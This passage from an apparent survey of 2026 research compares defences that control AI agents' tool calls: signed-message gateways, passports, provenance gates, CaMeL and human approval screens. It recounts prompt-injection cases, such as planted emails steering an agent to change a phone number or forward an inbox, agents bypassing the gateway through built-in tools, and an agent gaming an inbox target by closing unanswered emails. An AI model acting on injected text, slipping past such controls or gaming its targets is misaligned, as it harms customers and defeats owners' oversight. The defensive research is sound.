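1. Each user has a secret key. When a user sends a message, their software uses the key to sign the user's ID, the session, a fingerprint of the message, the time and a random number.
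2. The gateway checks the signature. It rejects messages outside a time window, 300 seconds by default, and any random number it has seen before, so an attacker can't reuse a captured message.
3. The first verified message ties the session to that user. The gateway rejects anyone else who writes in it.
4. With every tool call, the agent has to supply the ID of the latest verified message, which is valid only for a limited time.
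5. The gateway looks up the user's role and applies the owner's rules. These cover which roles may use the tool, which files, web addresses and recipients they may use it on, and how often.

The roles are owner, member, guest and system. By default, only owners can use the command line, files or email. The agent can't read or change the keys and rules, so text that persuades the model has no effect on them. The researcher who called himself Chris to fool Ash would have failed here, because he couldn't sign as Chris.

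The third step would cause problems in a shared Slack thread. For example, the gateway would have rejected Sam's message adding the vendor quotes to Jordan's request.

The system role appears to be for runs that no person starts. Kodathala counts a "designated system identity" as a user with its own key, so a scheduler could presumably sign a message, and the agent would then have whatever rights the owner gives that role. The gateway denies calls if there is no signed message. Kodathala doesn't test a run that the system starts. The scheduler's signature would prove that the job was genuine, but the agent would still read strangers' emails during it. Kodathala acknowledges the same limit for human users, since only the rules about arguments and frequency restrain injected text that takes effect under the active user's own authority.

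Kodathala tested the gateway by giving 15 models eight attack scenarios adapted from *Agents of Chaos* and running each scenario five times. A model failed a scenario if it attempted the dangerous action even once. Claude Fable 5 refused in all eight, while DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash refused in three. Claude Opus 4.8, the most expensive model in the test, refused in four. With the gateway in place, no attack reached a tool, and each decision took at most 0.03 milliseconds. As Kodathala says, it's unsurprising that a rule denying a tool to non-owners blocks them, but the rule makes the outcome independent of the model.

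The gateway did less well on simulated banking tasks that Kodathala used from AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark. The injected text arrives while the agent is working for the real user, so checking identity doesn't help. The gateway stopped all seven calls that served the attacker, but only because its rules included a list of known payees. The list also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 100% to 80% for both models. By the benchmark's measure, no attack succeeded even without the gateway.

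The gateway also protects only the tools that go through it. In tests with two agent programs, the model carried out the sensitive action with the program's built-in tools and never contacted the gateway. Kodathala's strongest remedy is to keep all passwords and keys on the gateway, so that a tool that bypasses it cannot access anything valuable.

### Rules that ignore the caller

*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes a check that does not involve the caller. Each agent has a "passport", a signed record of what it may do and within what limits. Before every tool call, software compares the call with the passport and a set of rules, then allows it, denies it or refers it to a person. If the passport is invalid or no rule covers the tool, the software denies the call.

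A timer-started run gets the same treatment as any other, because the passport belongs to the agent. But the software can't tell the owner from a stranger talking to the same agent. Kodathala rebuilt this design's rules and found that they stopped four of nine cases from *Agents of Chaos*, while aiAuthZ stopped all nine. He wrote both versions himself and describes the test as a comparison of components, not finished products.

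Uchibeke measured a median decision time of 53 milliseconds, excluding network time. He also reports a public contest in which people tried to talk a banking agent into making transfers. Under permissive rules, 74.6% of attempts succeeded, while none of the 879 attempts under the strictest rules did.

The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the strictest setting may have blocked all payments, not just fraudulent ones. The paper describes that setting as "zero capabilities, $0 limit", though elsewhere it says that transfers to approved recipients were possible. The contest doesn't show how many legitimate payments a usable set of rules would have blocked. Uchibeke also founded the company that develops the system.

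His reference software doesn't yet implement the option of referring a call to a person. Priya's job would need that option to hold an action until she comes back.

### Unattended runs with fixed limits

An owner can also make the decisions before the run starts. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes software that allows, denies or asks about each action an agent proposes. In one example, a scheduler starts a daily digest. Nobody is there to answer a prompt, so the owner sets the tools, the working folder and the maximum number of steps in advance. The agent has to save the digest and end with a line in a set format giving the file's name and the number of items. The run fails visibly if the software denies an action, the agent runs out of steps or the final line is missing, and the scheduler can then alert someone.

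This suits a digest because the owner knows what the job will need. The visible failure is also useful, since nobody is watching the run. But the closing line shows only that the agent finished, and an injected instruction could lead it to write a false digest and still add the correct line. The short list of tools limits the damage most, because an agent that can only read its sources and write one file has few ways to do anything worse than write a false digest.

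In another example, an agent may send a reply to a customer only if its confidence is at least 0.9. The model supplies that figure itself, so an email that can steer the reply can presumably raise the confidence too. Jin and colleagues use these examples as illustrations and report no measurements of how well the software works.

The agent could also save the reply as a draft instead of sending it. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026), which examines public n8n templates, says a saved Gmail draft preserves human control in a way that sending the email directly does not. A draft is also a simple way to hold an action until someone returns. The agent writes the replies overnight, and Priya sends or deletes them in the morning.

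A held action can go out of date, though. If the agent drafts a reply at midnight saying an item is in stock, the item may have sold out by nine in the morning. Priya should be able to see when the agent prepared each draft, and old drafts should expire.

The company could also make scheduled jobs lapse by giving each one an expiry date and a sponsor, a named employee who has to renew it. If Priya left, her nightly job would stop at the next expiry date unless a colleague took it on. An expiry date also limits how long an outsider's job can run, but not how much it does in that time. The agent in the AgentForger attack ran 288 times a day, so even a seven-day limit would have allowed 2,016 runs. With expiry dates, the company would sometimes lose a job it needs because nobody remembered to renew it.

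### The Agents Rule of Two

An owner also needs to decide which jobs can run unattended at all. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which Microsoft recommends for agents in code repositories, allows an agent at most two of three properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not work autonomously. At a minimum it needs supervision, such as human approval.

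Meta's example is an email assistant that reads a spam message telling it to forward the user's inbox. The owner can prevent this by letting the agent read only mail from trusted senders, by keeping it away from real data, or by letting it write only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the message. The first option doesn't work for a support inbox. The second doesn't work either, because the inbox itself is private. Under the third, Priya's job could summarise the mail and draft replies, but not send them to customers or change the help page without a person checking first.

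The rule allows an agent to have all three properties at different times. Meta says an agent can browse the web and then switch to internal systems, as long as it loses the ability to communicate and can't switch back. Meta also concedes that some background processes fit the rule badly because human approval would be "disruptive or ineffective", and it is researching whether other AI systems could supervise instead.

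Counting properties one session at a time is a problem for agents with a memory. If a stranger's email left a note in that memory in an earlier session, as in the health-check scenario, an owner who considers only the later session might count two properties and let the agent act alone. To count correctly, the owner needs a record of where the note came from.

### The provenance gate

Maloyan and Namiot propose a gate that keeps this record and uses it to decide which actions may go ahead. Every item that reaches the agent gets a label with its channel, its sender and the sender's device. If the agent makes something new from items b1, b2 and so on, the software combines their labels:

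```
Π(new item) = τ(b1) ∪ Π(b1) ∪ τ(b2) ∪ Π(b2) ∪ ...
```

τ(b1) is the label that item b1 got when it arrived, and Π(b1) is the set of labels from everything that went into it. The union means that labels accumulate and never disappear. Rewording a text doesn't remove them, because the software treats the model's own words in a tool call as a new item, with the labels of everything the model has read in that session.

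The gate checks actions that have effects outside the agent or last beyond the session, such as sending a message or creating a scheduled job. It collects the labels of everything that could have influenced the action and applies this rule:

```
allow if Π(action) ⊆ T, or if the owner has approved this exact action
```

T is the set of sources the owner trusts. If the software can't identify the source of every input to an action, the gate denies the action.

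Suppose Priya is the owner, and T contains her and the company's website. To keep the example short, the labels name only the sender.

| Day | Item | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | The stranger's email with the phone number | {stranger} |
| Monday | The current help page | {company} |
| Monday | A memory note that the agent writes from both | {stranger, company} |
| Thursday | Priya's stored instruction | {Priya} |
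| Thursday | A proposed change based on the note and the instruction | {stranger, company, Priya} |

The stranger isn't in T, so the gate denies Thursday's change unless Priya approves it, even though the agent didn't open the email that day.

Priya's approval covers only this change. The software computes a digest (a short fingerprint) from the type of action, everything that influenced it, its arguments, its target and the owner's device. The approval contains this digest, expires after a set time and can be used only once. If the agent alters one digit of the phone number after she approves it, the digest no longer matches and the gate denies the change.

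Maloyan and Namiot give a proof sketch for a theorem about the gate. It says that every action the gate allows either has only trusted sources or has a valid, unused approval from the owner for exactly that action. The theorem depends on seven assumptions:

1. Every time the agent reads or writes a tracked item, it passes through one of ten checkpoints.
2. The labels come from the connector's authenticated information about the sender, and the model can't edit them.
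3. The software can list everything that may have influenced an action. If it can't, it denies the action.
4. Approvals arrive only through a separate, hardware-protected channel that the model can't write to.
5. Each approval carries unforgeable proof of who issued it, which the software checks for itself.
6. Each approval has a unique number, and the software keeps a permanent record of the numbers already used.
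7. Different actions don't produce the same digest, and the software always encodes the same action the same way.

Even if the second assumption holds, text from a trusted colleague's stolen account gets a trusted label. The first assumption is probably the hardest to meet in a real agent, because one unmonitored way to write a file would break it. In the published code, five of the ten checkpoints work around OpenClaw's scheduler, with stand-ins for some of OpenClaw's functions.

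That code passes 42 tests, which suggests that it follows the rule. Maloyan and Namiot haven't deployed the gate, attacked it in use or measured how much legitimate work it would block. They plan a study that includes 50 ordinary tasks. The theorem specifies precisely what the gate would guarantee, but until someone runs the study, there is no evidence about whether people could work with the gate.

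### Separating the plan from what the agent reads

CaMeL, a design from 2025, also tracks where information comes from and stops that information from changing the agent's plan. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, the design uses one model to plan and another to process untrusted text. The second model's answers become values in the plan, each with a record that limits how the agent may use it. An interpreter carries out the plan and checks the owner's rules at every tool call.

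Priya's plan might be for the agent to find each email that reports a mistake, extract the correction and propose a change to the page. A sender can't add a step to this plan by asking for the customer list, but can still supply a false phone number, because the agent takes the number from an email. A rule could require approval for any value that comes from a stranger, but then the job would again have to wait for Priya.

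CaMeL doesn't need a caller when the run starts, since Priya's stored instruction can serve as the trusted request. That should make it a good fit for scheduled jobs with predictable steps. It seems much less suitable for a standing goal, where the next step depends on what the agent has just found. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which adapts CaMeL to groups of agents, had to add a description of each tool's output format because the planner writes its program before seeing any results. The paper describes this as a modest, one-time job.

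Tests from 2026 confirm that CaMeL stops most attacks but uses far more tokens. In *CapLite* (2026), a comparison of defences on small models, CaMeL let through 20 of 13,935 attacks and used 93,700 tokens per task, compared with 28,000 for an undefended agent. The published ratio of utility to tokens implies that agents using CaMeL completed about 27% of their tasks while under attack. Agents using another defence, Progent, completed 40.6%, but Progent let through 676 attacks. *CapLite* also proposes a rival to CaMeL that is cheaper to run.

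*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) found a similar trade-off with newly generated test cases. CaMeL reduced successful attacks from 17.5% to 2.5%, but its utility was 27.5%. Another defence kept 90% utility and let through 7.5% of attacks. These percentages are consistent with a test of only 40 cases, in which 2.5% is a single attack, so the gap between 2.5% and 7.5% may be partly chance. The gap in utility is too large to be due to chance.

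The overhead can be higher when an agent works through a graphical interface. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), CaMeL increased input tokens by 64% and output tokens about 35-fold on 17 tasks. The runs with CaMeL allowed up to five attempts per task, which may explain part of the increase.

### The same phone number under each design

Going by their published rules, the four designs would treat the two wrong phone numbers as follows.

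| Design | Priya's nightly job, with a stranger's number | Omar's request, with two digits swapped |
|---|---|---|
| aiAuthZ | Denied without a signed message. If the scheduler signs one, allowed if the system role may propose changes | Allowed if Omar's role may propose changes |
| Pre-action authorisation | Allowed if the agent's passport covers such changes | Allowed on the same condition |
| Provenance gate | Denied unless the owner approves this exact change | Allowed if everything in the session comes from trusted sources |
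| CaMeL | Depends on the owner's rule for values taken from email | Allowed if the owner's rules permit the change |

The provenance gate and CaMeL can treat the two cases differently because they track where the number came from. Neither catches Omar's mistake, because Omar is a trusted source.

A narrower rule could compare any new phone number with a list of the company's own numbers. It would reject the stranger's number and probably Omar's as well. Uchibeke's rules can already check whether a value is on a list, and this check doesn't need a caller or any tracking of sources. But the company has to foresee that somebody might change the phone number, and it will need a different rule for the returns address.

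### When nearly everything needs approval

The provenance gate treats everything the model has read in the session as a possible influence. Once Priya's job opens its first email from a stranger, every later message or change needs approval, including replies to other customers. Researchers call this *label creep*. Starting a new session for each email would keep one customer's text out of the reply to another, but each reply would still need approval because it answers a stranger.

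Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated label creep in groups of agents. Their labels mark sensitive data but spread in much the same way. Using more agents and giving the sensitive tools to only a few of them reduced the share of tool calls that were labelled sensitive. Direct links between agents also helped, because information then didn't pass through agents that didn't need it. But the number of links to monitor could grow with the square of the number of agents. Even the best arrangement didn't stop labels from spreading to steps that depended on labelled data.

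The simulation involved no language models or real work, so it doesn't show how much useful work a company would lose. But it suggests that rearranging agents isn't enough and that a company also needs safe ways to remove labels. For example, the software could remove the stranger's label from a phone number after finding that number in the company's own records.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes other ways to reduce the number of approvals. An agent can plan its work with these labels in mind, or the software can estimate how much each source contributed to a result. Estimates would spare Priya some approval requests, but the software could underestimate how much an important email contributed.

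### Approving without reading

A control that sends every doubtful action to a person works only if that person notices the harmful ones. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested this with 80 unpaid volunteers. Each volunteer used one of four approval screens to decide whether to allow 12 actions proposed by an agent, half of them harmful.

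| What the screen showed | Harmful actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original instructions and a full history as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

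With the ordinary short prompt, volunteers approved more than half of the harmful actions. More information helped a good deal, but it took longer and they found it more demanding. The consequence screen did best, though its advantage over the full history is uncertain. The adjusted difference was 7.9 percentage points (95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse).

The study's results may be better than a company would get. The volunteers worked for about 20 minutes, and half the requests were harmful. Priya might approve hundreds of harmless replies before she sees a harmful one, and by then she may have stopped reading closely. At the study's median times, reviewing 60 replies every morning would take her about 16 minutes with the short prompt and 33 minutes with the consequence screen.

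*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that an agent whose approvals are a formality is more autonomous in practice than its policy describes. It recommends recording how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. It also recommends giving reviewers proposals with serious errors to see whether they notice, and having the software block those proposals from taking effect. A company could easily do this with the drafts Priya reviews. If she approved most of the planted errors, the company would know that her approval was not an effective safeguard.

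### Permitted actions that cause harm

Even an attentive reviewer can miss the harm if the screen shows only the next action. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. An injected instruction leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both approved, and only the file's history shows that sending it breaks the user's instruction.

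Kodathala and Uchibeke acknowledge that their systems can miss harm that builds up over several permitted calls. Uchibeke gives the example of many small transfers that together exceed a limit, and his next version is meant to keep running totals.

Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks what went into each file and compares the result with the user's instructions. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it blocked actions on its own, the share of harmful effects that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%, though the blocking interfered slightly with legitimate tasks. This is encouraging for unattended runs because the monitor doesn't need a person to answer a prompt, and it blocks an action when it lacks the evidence to decide.

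The monitor can only enforce a restriction that somebody has stated, such as "summary totals only". The agent could meet Helen's target for unanswered emails by marking old ones as resolved, using a permitted tool on the company's own inbox. The monitor would block this only if Helen had written that the agent may not close an email without answering it, and she probably wouldn't think of every such shortcut before the first night.
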